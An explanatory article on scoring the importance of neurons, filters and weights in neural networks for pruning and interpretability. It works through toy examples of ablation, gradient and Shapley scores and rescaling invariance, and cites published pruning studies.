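# How to measure the importance of units and weights in a neural network

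## What is being scored, and for what purpose

An importance score is a number used to rank one part of a neural network against the others. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on many learned numbers. ResNet50 has more than 25 million of these numbers and VGG16 has more than 138 million; both are widely used image classifiers (Vadera and Ameen, 2021, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*). Large language models have billions. Because nobody sets these numbers by hand, engineers who want a smaller network have to find out which parts it could do without, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have to find out which parts contribute to a particular output.

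Researchers have scored units and weights both to shrink networks and to understand them since the early years of the subject. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky complained that when you open up a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo", and proposed a score for each unit to help people trim and understand the network. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork listed lower storage requirements and, in some cases, the extraction of rules among the reasons for removing weights. The two goals overlap less than such lists suggest, and no single definition of importance serves both.

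### Units, weights and activations

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is large enough to illustrate the basic terms.

A unit is one computing element whose output other parts of the network use. The simplest kind is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, usually with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A weight is one learned number, usually the strength of a single connection. As an example without biases, suppose the two inputs are 2 and 1, and hidden unit A has weights of 1.5 and −1. Its sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2.

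The next function is often a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With a ReLU, unit A outputs 2. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. If the inputs were 1 and 2 instead, the sum would be −0.5 and the activation 0. Activations change with the input while weights stay fixed, so any score based on activations depends on which inputs someone chose to run.

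Suppose hidden unit B has weights of −1 and 3, which give it an activation of 1 on the original inputs. The output unit multiplies A's activation of 2 by 2.5 and B's by 1, then adds the results to get the network's answer, 6. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but it can still lower the answer, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. If A's outgoing weight were −2.5, A would subtract 5 from the answer instead of adding 5.

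A and B are called "hidden" because they sit between the input and the output. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, the name comes from the fact that nobody knows in advance what these units should compute, so the network has to learn it during training. This also makes their importance hard to judge because, unlike input units, they don't stand for something a person chose, such as the brightness of a pixel.

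People also score elements larger than neurons. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image to detect one pattern; a 3 × 3 filter over the three colour channels of a photograph has 27 weights. An attention head is a component of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another. An expert is one of several parallel sub-networks, of which the model runs only a few for each word. The meaning of a score depends on the kind of element. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studies a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 336 attention heads and 250,880 neurons between its attention layers, 8,960 to a layer. Each head works with 128 numbers at a time and each neuron outputs one, so losing a head is very different from losing a neuron. A claim about "the important units" of such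 a model is hard to interpret unless it specifies the kind of unit.

One weight can control many connections, because some networks reuse the same learned number in many places, as a filter does when it slides across its input. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla (around 1989), studied a digit recogniser with about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 free parameters controlling them. Deleting one of those parameters could remove dozens of connections.

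### The loss and its derivatives

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the right answer in the small example is 5 and the loss is the squared error, then the loss is (6 − 5)² = 1. Language models generally use a different loss, which depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 2.30 if it was 0.1.

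The gradient is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when its weight changes slightly. Raising A's outgoing weight from 2.5 to 2.51 changes the answer to 6.02 and the loss to 1.0404. The loss rises by about four times as much as the weight, so the gradient entry for that weight is 4. The same calculation gives 2 for B's outgoing weight.

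The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each gradient entry changes as each weight moves. The same nudge of 0.01 to A's outgoing weight changes A's gradient entry from 4 to 4.08 and B's from 2 to 2.04, so the second derivatives are 8 and 4. These form the top row of the table for these two weights, and the bottom row is 4 and 2.

The two off-diagonal 4s matter when someone removes more than one weight. Setting A's outgoing weight to zero raises the loss from 1 to 16. Setting only B's to zero lowers the loss to 0, because the network had overshot the target by exactly B's contribution. These changes, +15 and −1, add up to a rise of 14, but removing both weights raises the loss by 24. The extra 10 comes from the interaction between the two weights, which the off-diagonal entries represent.

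The Hessian of a network with n weights has n × n entries, and its size is a practical obstacle. Le Cun and colleagues called theirs enormous when it had about 6.5 million entries for roughly 2,600 parameters. For ResNet50, it would have more than 600 trillion. Methods that use second derivatives therefore almost always use only part of the Hessian or an approximation to it.

### Scoring in order to remove

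Pruning means removing weights or units from a trained network to make it smaller or reduce the compute it needs, while keeping most of its performance. The usual procedure is to score the weights or units, delete the lowest-scoring ones, retrain the rest, and possibly repeat the process. Deleting a weight normally means setting it to 0 and keeping it there.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. In the small example, an engineer might set A's second incoming weight to 0, which leaves a network of the same shape with five working weights out of six. Structured pruning removes whole elements such as neurons, filters, heads or layers. Removing unit A means deleting its two incoming weights and its outgoing one, which leaves one hidden unit and three weights.

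Unstructured pruning scatters zeros irregularly through the network's weight matrices, so real speedups often need special hardware or software (*One Shot vs. Iterative*, 2025). Structured pruning leaves smaller matrices with no gaps, which ordinary hardware handles well, but removing a large share of the network this way is harder. Unstructured pruning generally keeps more accuracy for each element removed (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025). This is to be expected, because deleting a filter removes its useful weights along with its useless ones.

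Pruning removes the parts with the lowest scores, so it makes little difference whether the most important unit ranks first or fifth. Removing hundreds or thousands of low-scoring parts together should do little harm, but the example with A and B shows that scoring parts one at a time may not guarantee this.

"Little harm" also needs a definition, because the loss is only a stand-in for what a model's users care about. Mishra pruned heads from a 7-billion-parameter model using two importance rankings, then measured each pruned model's accuracy on school maths problems and its loss on written-out reasoning. The model with the lower loss was less accurate, by 20.5 points on average, though with only three runs the accuracy gap could still be due to chance.

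### Scoring in order to explain

Interpretability researchers look for the units at the top of the ranking, often to answer a much narrower question. Dhamdhere and colleagues ask how important a hidden unit is to the network's prediction for one particular input, or for a set of inputs such as all the pictures of one class. They want importance to have a sign as well as a size, because a unit that makes the label "dog" less likely has a different role from one that makes it more likely, even if removing either would reduce average accuracy equally.

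Others look for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) search for circuits, which are sparse subnetworks that accomplish a specific task. They test their method on indirect object identification, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One of their tools is pruning, which they use to remove whatever the model does not need for this task. The remaining circuit may be useless for everything else, so it could fail as a compressed model without being any worse as an explanation of how the model does the task.

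The same experiment can thus serve both interpretation and pruning. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019), a study of networks that control simulated robot arms, describes removing single units as a way to understand a network and notes how close this is to pruning. If removing a unit causes a large drop in performance, an interpreter has reason to study that unit, while an engineer has reason to keep it and move on to the next candidate.

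The parts of a car show how the answers can differ. Suppose the owner lives in a dry town and makes 300 trips a year, two of them in the rain. A mechanic who wants the lightest car that can still manage nearly every trip can remove the windscreen wipers, which spoils only those two trips. But the wipers are the first thing to mention when explaining how the driver could see the road on a rainy trip. The fuel pump doesn't help explain why the driver turned left at a certain junction, although every trip needs it.

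The same thing happens in a network that Mozer and Smolensky built with four on/off inputs. Its output should be on when the first two inputs are both on (the general rule) or when all four are off (the exception). After training, one hidden unit handles the rule and another handles the exception. The exception unit is needed for only one of the 16 possible inputs, so it is the obvious unit to cut, and the trimmed network still handles the other 15. But when all four inputs are off, that unit turns the output on, and an explanation of that prediction would be wrong without it.

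Removing units can also make a network easier to explain. Mozer and Smolensky thought that a person trying to understand a network's general behaviour might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is right in all of them. On that view, the unit that handles the exceptions gets in the way. So anyone who scores units for the sake of explanation also has to specify whether they want to explain one prediction or the rule that covers most of them.

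### The families of score

The scores in use fall into six families. Many published methods combine two or more of them.

| Family | The question it answers | Usually applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | How much worse does the network do without this part? | Units and groups of units |
| Size | How large are the learned numbers that make up this part? | Weights and filters |
| Activity | How strongly, or how often, does this unit respond to the inputs? | Units |
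| Estimated loss change | How much would the loss rise if someone deleted this part, judging from derivatives alone? | Weights and units |
| Conductance | How much of this prediction flows through this hidden unit as the input moves from a neutral one to the actual one? | Hidden units |
| Redundancy | Could other parts of the network supply what this part supplies? | Pairs and groups of units |

Vadera and Ameen sorted more than 150 studies of pruning into groups. Their groups for magnitude, similarity between parts and sensitivity of the loss together cover most of this table. Most of the other groups contain methods that shrink a network by other means, such as storing each weight with less precision. Conductance has no group of its own, which is unsurprising because it came from work on explaining predictions.

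The families of scores are not reliably interchangeable. *Neuroplasticity in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview, finds no universally best criterion for pruning because architectures, applications and training methods vary so much. *Shannon observables* (2025) compares five standard scores with the drop in accuracy measured when each neuron is removed in turn. The scores include the size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and two measures of its activity. The networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each. None of the five scores tracked the drop in accuracy significantly in all three layers. These networks are very small, and most of their hidden neurons were close to their maximum or minimum output for almost every input. The activity scores therefore had little variation to work with and might do better in other networks.

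## Why there is no single definition, and the choices that fix one

Two people can measure the importance of the same unit correctly and get different numbers, because the claim "this unit is important" is incomplete. To complete it, someone has to fix six things:

1. The part scored, which may be one weight, one unit or a group of them.
2. The quantity affected, such as the loss, the accuracy or one particular output, and whether rises and falls count as opposites (a signed score) or only by their size (an absolute one).
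3. The inputs on which to measure that quantity.
4. The replacement value, which is the number that stands in for the part's output once the part has gone.
5. Whether the other parts of the network are still in place.
6. Whether anyone repairs the network afterwards by adjusting the weights that remain.

Researchers who explain predictions have drawn up a similar list of choices for scoring the inputs to a model, such as the pixels of an image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts scoring methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they condense the results into one score per feature. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) adds that a researcher can replace one method's way of removing features with another's and keep the other two choices. Units and weights need a longer list, partly because someone has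 to decide what counts as a part and because engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) treats deleting a hidden unit as a special case of replacing it, in which the replacement is a constant. Several known scores then follow from choosing what replaces the unit and how to measure the resulting change.

### Four units and three inputs

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much these choices matter. It has four hidden units, A to D, and receives three different inputs equally often. Its output is the weighted sum of the units' activations plus a bias, which is currently 0 but can change in training. A's outgoing weight is 0.1, and the other three units each have an outgoing weight of 1.

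| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of A (weight 0.1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Activation of B (weight 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation of C (weight 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation of D (weight 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A adds 1 to every output, B and C each add 2 to the second output, and D adds 3 to the third. The outputs are therefore 1, 5 and 4, the same as the targets. The loss is the squared error averaged over the three inputs, so it starts at 0.

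Seven ways of scoring the units give these results:

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-order gradient score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after setting the unit to 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Loss after setting the unit to its mean | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Loss after setting the unit to 0 and refitting the output weights and bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
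| Shapley share of the loss | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4 |

A is the most important unit by mean activation and the least important by weight. Removing A raises the loss by 1 if its value is replaced with 0, but does not raise it if the value is replaced with A's mean. D ranks first in all four rows that involve removing units and measuring the loss, so different choices can also give the same top unit.

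The first two rows follow from the set-up. The gradient score multiplies a weight by the first derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, which gives a quick estimate of how removing the weight would change the loss. With a squared error, the derivative for an outgoing weight is the average of 2 × error × activation. Every error is 0, so every score is 0, even though removing any of these units increases the loss. This is why Le Cun and colleagues, and later Hassibi and Stork, used second derivatives.

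We can compute the fourth row from the errors alone. Setting A to 0 lowers every output by 1, so the loss is the average of 1², 1² and 1², which is 1. Setting B to 0 lowers the second output by 2 and doesn't change the others, so the loss is 2²/3, or 1.33. The same goes for C. Setting D to 0 lowers the third output by 3, so the loss is 3²/3, or 3.

### Changing one choice at a time

The figures for setting a unit to 0 come from removing a single unit from the otherwise intact network, averaging the loss over all three inputs, and making no repair afterwards. Changing any of these choices can alter the result.

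The choice of replacement value matters most for A. A's activation is always 10, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Replacing B with its mean of 2/3 on every input raises the first and third outputs by 2/3 and lowers the second by 4/3, so the loss, which is the average of the squared changes, is (4/9 + 16/9 + 4/9)/3 ≈ 0.89. Replacing D with its mean of 1 raises the first two outputs by 1 and lowers the third by 2, for a loss of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

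The choice between the two replacement values determines whether A's importance includes the constant 1 that A adds to each output. An engineer can supply that constant without A. Asiaee shows that holding a unit at a fixed value is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding that value, times its outgoing weight, to the bias. Here 10 × 0.1 = 1, so a network with only B, C and D and a bias of 1 gives exactly the original outputs.

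A further step is to refit the output weights and the bias after setting a unit to 0, so that the loss is as small as possible. If A is removed, the bias rises to 1 and the loss returns to 0. If B or C is removed, the other's weight doubles to 2 and the loss again returns to 0. Only removing D leaves a loss above 0 after refitting, because D was the only unit that responded differently to inputs 1 and 3. The refitted network has to give both inputs the same output, and the best compromise between their targets of 1 and 4 is 2.5. This is wrong by 1.5 on each, so the loss is (2.25 + 2.25)/3 = 1.5.

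Retraining also removed most of the difference between pruning methods in a much larger network. Asiaee pruned between a quarter and three quarters of the units in one layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier that recognised 84.62% of pictures from 100 classes. One method, which replaces each removed unit with a weighted combination of the remaining units, cut the network's accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%. Deleting units at random left it above 83%. After ten more passes through the training data, all six methods in the comparison finished within 0.7 points of the original accuracy, and random deletion had the best single result, 85.30%. Accuracy before retraining was therefore almost no guide to accuracy afterwards. Asiaee ran each setting only once and pruned only the network's last block, which probably had capacity to spare, so a good importance score might still help in a harder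 case.

The figure of 1.33 for B holds only while C is in place. If both are set to 0, the second output falls by 4 and the loss is 16/3, or 5.33. Removing B therefore raises the loss by 1.33 when C is present and by 4 when C has already been removed. Refitting after both are removed lowers the loss only to (4 + 4)/3, or 2.67, because no remaining unit distinguishes input 1 from input 2 and the best the network can do is output 3 for both, against targets of 1 and 5. By contrast, removing either unit alone did not raise the loss after refitting.

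With the Shapley value, from game theory, we don't have to choose which other units are in place. It is the increase in squared error from removing a unit, averaged over every order in which all four could be removed. Suppose that on a given input the units already removed had contributed r in total, so the error is r. Removing another unit, which contributes k, raises the squared error from r² to (r + k)², an increase of k² + 2rk. Each of the other units is removed earlier in half of the orders, so r averages half of their total contribution. The average increase is therefore k² plus k times the total contribution of the others, which equals k times the full output.

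For A, that gives 1 × 1, 1 × 5 and 1 × 4 on the three inputs, an average of 3.33. B and C each get 2 × 5 on the second input and zero on the others, which also averages 3.33. D gets 3 × 4 on the third input and zero on the others, which averages 4. The shares add up to 14, the loss with all four units removed. A scores much higher here than when it is the only unit removed, because a squared error grows faster when there is already an error to add to.

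How the network is divided into parts can change which part ranks first. If B and C belong to the same filter and an engineer scores them together, the filter's score is 5.33, which ranks it above D. Each hidden unit in this network has only one outgoing weight, so deleting that weight is the same as silencing the unit. But a unit in a real network usually feeds many others, and deleting one outgoing weight removes only one of its effects. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe their three measures of a weight's importance as "complementary rather than interchangeable" in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*

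D's rank also depends on how common input 3 is. If input 3 makes up a fraction p of the inputs, setting D to 0 has an average effect of 9p, while setting A to 0 has an average effect of 1 whatever the mixture. A therefore matters more than D when input 3 makes up less than one ninth of the inputs. If we care only about input 1, A is the only unit that matters.

Finally, suppose the output decides a yes-or-no answer, with "yes" for anything above 2.5. The original answers are no, yes and yes. Setting A, B or C to 0 changes none of these answers, so these units have no importance when measured by accuracy. Setting D to 0 lowers the third output to 1 and makes that answer wrong. The result also depends on whether we average signed or absolute changes. When we replace a unit with its mean, the rises and falls in the output cancel, so the average signed change is 0 for every unit. The average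 absolute change is 0 for A, 0.89 for B and C, and 1.33 for D.

### The same function with different numbers

The measures in the first two rows of the table have a more basic defect: they can change even when the model's predictions don't. This is easiest to see in a model without hidden units. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) describes one with two inputs and weights of 10 and 0.1. If someone measures the second input in kilometres instead of metres, its values shrink by a factor of 1,000. Its weight then has to grow to 100 to keep the predictions the same, which makes the weight that looked negligible the larger of the two.

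Nothing fixes the units of measurement inside a network, so the same thing can happen to a hidden unit. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the operation: multiply a unit's incoming weights and its bias by some positive number c, and divide its outgoing weights by c. If the unit's weighted sum was z, it is now cz. Because c is positive, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so the activation grows by a factor of c. The next layer used to multiply the activation by v and now multiplies it by v/c:

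(v/c) × c × ReLU(z) = v × ReLU(z)

The c cancels for every input, and each ReLU unit can have its own c. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks with the usual components of image classifiers, such as convolutions and connections that skip layers.

In the four-unit network, rescaling unit A with c = 0.1 gives it a mean activation of 1 and a weight of 1, the same as D's. With c = 0.01, its mean activation is 0.1 and its weight is 10, so A goes from the highest mean activation and smallest weight in the network to the lowest mean activation and largest weight. Neither rescaling changes the network's outputs or the loss after setting A to 0 or to its mean. Weight magnitude and raw activation therefore cannot be measuring a property of the function alone, which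 rules out both as definitions of importance.

Some removal scores also fail this test. Suppose we always replace a unit's activation with 1. In the original network, this lowers A's contribution from 1 to 0.1 and changes every output. In the version rescaled with c = 0.1, it changes nothing because A's activation is already 1. Replacing the activation with zero or with its mean avoids the problem, because zero stays zero when multiplied by c and the mean scales with the activation.

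Asiaee proves the corresponding result for the variance of a unit's activation, which some pruning methods use as a score. Rescaling multiplies the variance by c², so choosing c for each unit can produce any ranking of the units whose activation varies. Multiplying the variance by the sum of the squared outgoing weights removes the dependence on c. In the four-unit network, this product is 0 for A, 0.89 for both B and C, and 2 for D. Each value equals the loss after setting that unit to its mean.

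Asiaee tested how much this matters in a trained image classifier by rescaling each of the 256 units in its last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. Asiaee used each score to choose which half of the units to keep, once before rescaling and once after, and measured agreement as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Two halves picked at random would have an agreement of about 0.33. Agreement was 0.35 for variance and 0.36 for magnitude. It was 1.00 for variance multiplied by the squared outgoing weights, as the proof implies.

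Gonon and colleagues measured how this rescaling affects accuracy. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to 67.7% accuracy. They then multiplied channels in its convolutional layers by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, and divided the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor. Next, they deleted the smallest weights, reset the surviving ones to values saved early in training, and retrained the network. The rescaling could therefore affect the result only by changing which weights they deleted.

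| Share of weights deleted | Magnitude, no rescaling | Magnitude after rescaling | Path score, with or without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.0% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 66.5% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

The path score is an alternative to magnitude. For each weight, it takes every route through the network that uses that weight, multiplies the absolute values of the weights along the route, and adds up the products. Multiplying the weights into a unit by c and dividing the weights out of it by c doesn't change the score, because the two factors cancel along every route through the unit.

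Without the rescaling, though, magnitude did slightly better than the path score at every level. Ordinary training doesn't multiply channels by 4,096, and the weights it produces are less arbitrary than the symmetry allows. Many training methods include regularisation, often a penalty on the size of the weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a unit whose incoming squares add up to P and whose outgoing squares add up to Q contributes c²P + Q/c² to the penalty after rescaling by c. This contribution is smallest when the two terms are equal, so the penalty favours one of the many equivalent versions of each unit, and comparing sizes makes more sense as a result.

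*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports findings that fit this explanation. The average size of a neuron's weights correlated strongly with its contribution to performance in networks trained with regularisation, especially a penalty on the weights' absolute values, however many neurons the network had. Without regularisation, the correlation was weaker in networks with barely enough neurons for the task and rose as the researchers added more. In the tiny digit classifiers of *Shannon observables*, the relation between the size of a neuron's weights and the damage from removing that neuron changed sign from one layer to another.

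A score can be useful even if it fails as a definition of importance. In *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale*, Curci, Mocanu and Pechenizkiyi (2021) call the importance of hidden units "still an open problem" and score each unit by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Rescaling can change this sum to any positive number. Still, they used it during training to cut a classifier of clothing images from 126,302 weights to 26,111, and accuracy fell only from 90.48% to 89.43%.

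### Choosing a set of parts to delete

A fully specified score for each unit still doesn't settle which units to delete together. Suppose an engineer wants to keep only one of the four units and scores each by the loss after setting it to 0. The three lowest scores belong to A, B and C, so the engineer deletes those and keeps D. The losses for every option are as follows:

| Unit kept | Others set to 0 | Others set to their means | Others set to 0, then refitting |
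|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.33 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| B or C | 8.67 | 1.56 | 1.5 |
| D | 9 | 3.56 | 2.67 |

When the other units are set to 0, D is the worst unit to keep and A, which has the lowest score, is the best. D has the highest individual score under all three procedures, but it isn't the best unit to keep under any of them.

The individual scores mislead because each is measured with the other three units in place. B and C score low because each partly compensates for the loss of the other. That justifies deleting one of them, but deleting both adds a large error. A scores 1 because deleting it alone introduces an error of 1 into outputs that are otherwise right. With B and C removed, the second output is already wrong by 4, and deleting A as well raises its squared error from 16 to 25.

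Engineers face a subset-selection problem when they look for the k parts out of n whose joint removal raises the loss least. Asiaee writes structured pruning in this form, but also chooses the replacement values, and notes that searching for the exact answer takes a lot of computation. Four units have only 16 possible subsets, but one of Asiaee's experiments required keeping 32 channels out of 64, which can be done in about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly 58,000 years. For the layer of 256 units, the number of ways to keep half has 76 digits.

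A common compromise is to delete one part, score the remaining parts again, and repeat. In the four-unit network, with 0 as the replacement value, this method deletes A first, for a loss of 1. Deleting either B or C next raises the loss to 3.67. If B is deleted, the third deletion is D, because that raises the loss to 8.67, while deleting C would raise it to 9. The final loss is lower than the original plan's but higher than the best possible loss of 8.33, because the method deletes A first and never restores a deleted part. For the 64 channels, this method needs 1,552 tests.

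Rescoring also helped in a trained network. Asiaee compared pruned networks with their originals by copying some activations from one input's run into another's and checking whether the two networks still chose the same class. With half the units removed, recomputing one of the scores during pruning raised agreement from 58.4% to 61.4%.

Gonon and colleagues say that, in principle, pruners should recompute both their own path score and loss-based scores after every deletion, since removing one weight changes the effect of removing the others. They didn't do this because of the engineering it would take. They do prove that removing any set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of those weights' path scores, multiplied by the largest absolute value in the input or by 1, whichever is greater. Adding up individual scores can therefore give an upper bound on the change in output, though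 it doesn't find the best set to remove.

### Whether deletion loss settles the question

One precise definition dates from the 1980s: the importance of a part is the change in the loss when someone deletes it. Le Cun and colleagues called this the saliency of a parameter. Anyone can measure it, and rescaling a unit does not affect it. It is also exactly what an engineer needs to know before deleting one weight and leaving everything else alone.

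But this definition is precise only because it fixes all six choices: one part is removed, the measure is the loss, the data are the training data, the replacement value is 0, every other part stays in place, and nothing is refitted afterwards. Other choices are just as precise but can give different results. Removing B raises the loss by 1.33 under this definition, by 0.89 if B is replaced with its mean, by 4 if C has already been removed, and by 0 if the remaining parts are refitted.

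Setting a deleted part to 0 is well justified for a single weight, because a deleted weight contributes nothing. The argument is weaker for a unit, because an engineer who deletes A can either leave the bias alone or raise it to 1. Both resulting networks lack A and are the same size, but one has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0.

The definition also seldom matches practice. To explain predictions, Dhamdhere and colleagues silence one filter and look at the network's score for the label it ranked first, on one image at a time. The pruning experiments described above remove many parts together and then retrain.

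| Choice | Dhamdhere and colleagues | Asiaee, on DeiT-Tiny | Gonon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | One filter | Units of one layer | Single weights |
| Quantity | Score of the top label | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Inputs | One image at a time | Validation images | Test images |
| Replacement value | 0 | Varies with the method | 0 |
| Other parts | All in place | 25% to 75% of the layer removed together | 10% to 80% of weights removed together |
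| Repair | None | Ten passes through the training data | Reset to early values, then 85 passes |

Once someone has settled the six choices, the effect of removing A is a fact about the network, and anyone who makes the same choices will get the same number. The choices have to depend on what the measurement is for. An engineer who will refit the output weights has no reason to keep A, but someone explaining why the output for input 1 is 1 and not 0 has to mention A, because no other hidden unit is active on that input.

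## Removing a part and measuring the damage

The most direct way to find out how much a network depends on a part is to run the network without it. Interpretability researchers call this ablation, and the steps are the same for a neuron, a filter or an attention head:

1. Choose the part, the replacement value, the inputs and the measure, such as the average loss.
2. Run the intact network on all the inputs and record the measure.
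3. Run it on the same inputs again, overwriting the part's output with the replacement value each time. Leave every weight as it was, and let the later layers work with the altered value.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the average loss is 0.80 with a filter in place and 0.95 without it, the filter's score is 0.15.

The intact network needs only one pass over the data, but step 3 needs a new pass for each part. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) scored VGG16 this way in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, after retraining it to recognise 200 species of bird. The network has 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of its convolutional filters) and the training set has nearly 6,000 images, so scoring every feature map takes about 25 million single-image runs.

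### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky first considered judging a unit by its outgoing weights, and gave four reasons why a unit with large weights might still contribute little. The effects of the weights could cancel out. The units that receive them might already be close to their maximum output, so that extra input hardly changes anything. Those units might have small outgoing weights of their own. Or the unit's activity might be almost constant, in which case a bias could do the same job. They concluded that the thing to measure is how well the network does with and without the unit:

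relevance of a unit = error without the unit − error with the unit

With n units and p training examples, this takes about n × p runs. To avoid the cost, they put an imaginary gate on each unit, a coefficient α that multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. The relevance is then the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1, and they estimated this difference from the slope of the error E at α = 1:

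relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α

If the error falls at a rate of 0.3 as α rises towards 1, then moving α from 1 to 0 should add about 0.3 to the error, provided the slope stays constant. A backward pass like the one used in training gives the slope for every unit at once, without changing any α. Because the slope fluctuated strongly over time, Mozer and Smolensky used a running average that kept 80% of the old value and added 20% of the new one.

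They tried the score on a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A always matched the correct output, so the network needed nothing else, but B and C were also correlated with it. The figures for the weights and the relevance are averages over 100 trained networks:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight into the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
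| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Judged by its weight, B is more than a third as important as A, but its estimated relevance is close to zero because B only repeats part of what A already supplies. Training gave B a weight because B predicts the answer fairly well, even though it is redundant. When Mozer and Smolensky removed the inputs and measured the error, A's relevance was 5.36 and the relevance of the others was again negligible. The estimate correctly identified A as the most important input, but it was less than a tenth of A's measured relevance, so it was more useful for ranking inputs than for predicting the damage from removing them.

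The choice of error matters too. In the network with one hidden unit for a general rule and another for a single exception, Mozer and Smolensky estimated each unit's relevance twice, once from the absolute error and once from the squared error:

| Error used for the estimate | Rule unit | Exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Squared | 0.029 | 0.033 |

The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, so the absolute error ranks the units sensibly and the squared error reverses the order. This happens because the slope of the squared error includes the factor 2 × error, so it shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target, while the slope of the absolute error does not shrink. The same factor is why every unit in the four-unit example had a gradient score of 0.

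After training, the output was very close to the target on the 15 ordinary inputs, but the exception was always learned last and still had a larger error. Suppose the remaining error is 0.02 on each ordinary input and 0.4 on the exception, and the output changes at a rate of 1 as the gate moves. The absolute error gives the rule unit a total of 15 and the exception unit 1. The squared error gives the rule unit 15 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.6 and the exception unit 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it ranks the exception unit higher. This estimate mixes how much a unit matters with how much the network still has to learn about the inputs that unit handles. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with the squared error but scored units with the absolute one. The flaw is only in the estimate, since actually removing the rule unit would spoil many outputs under either kind of error.

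To trim a network, Mozer and Smolensky deleted the unit with the lowest estimated relevance, retrained, and repeated. One task was to sort drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features, where either of two pairs of features is enough to sort them perfectly. The method cut the seven inputs down to one of these pairs in all 100 attempts. Random deletion would succeed 9.5% of the time, since only two of the 21 possible pairs work. In another task, networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs, but networks that started with eight and shrank to four never failed. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that a network that had lost a hidden unit often still met its performance target before any retraining.

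### When removal makes the network better

Removing a part can also lower the loss, and a pruner has to decide what to do with such a part. Molchanov and colleagues call the measured change in loss the oracle, because it is the best available guide to which part to delete next, and they define two versions:

oracle-loss = loss without the part − loss with the part

oracle-abs = the absolute value of that difference

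Suppose removing three filters one at a time changes the loss by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.5. Oracle-loss removes the −0.3 filter first because it has the lowest score. Oracle-abs gives that filter a score of 0.3, so it removes the +0.1 filter first.

Molchanov and colleagues compared the signed and absolute scores on their bird classifier. They computed each score once, then deleted feature maps in order without retraining or rescoring. The absolute score, oracle-abs, kept accuracy higher, although the signed score removes the most harmful feature maps first. They suggest that large changes in either direction accumulate and make the network unstable. Another reason may be that deleting a harmful filter can stop helping once its neighbours are gone. The comparison covers one network on one task and uses accuracy on the training images, so it doesn't show that the absolute score is always better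 for pruning.

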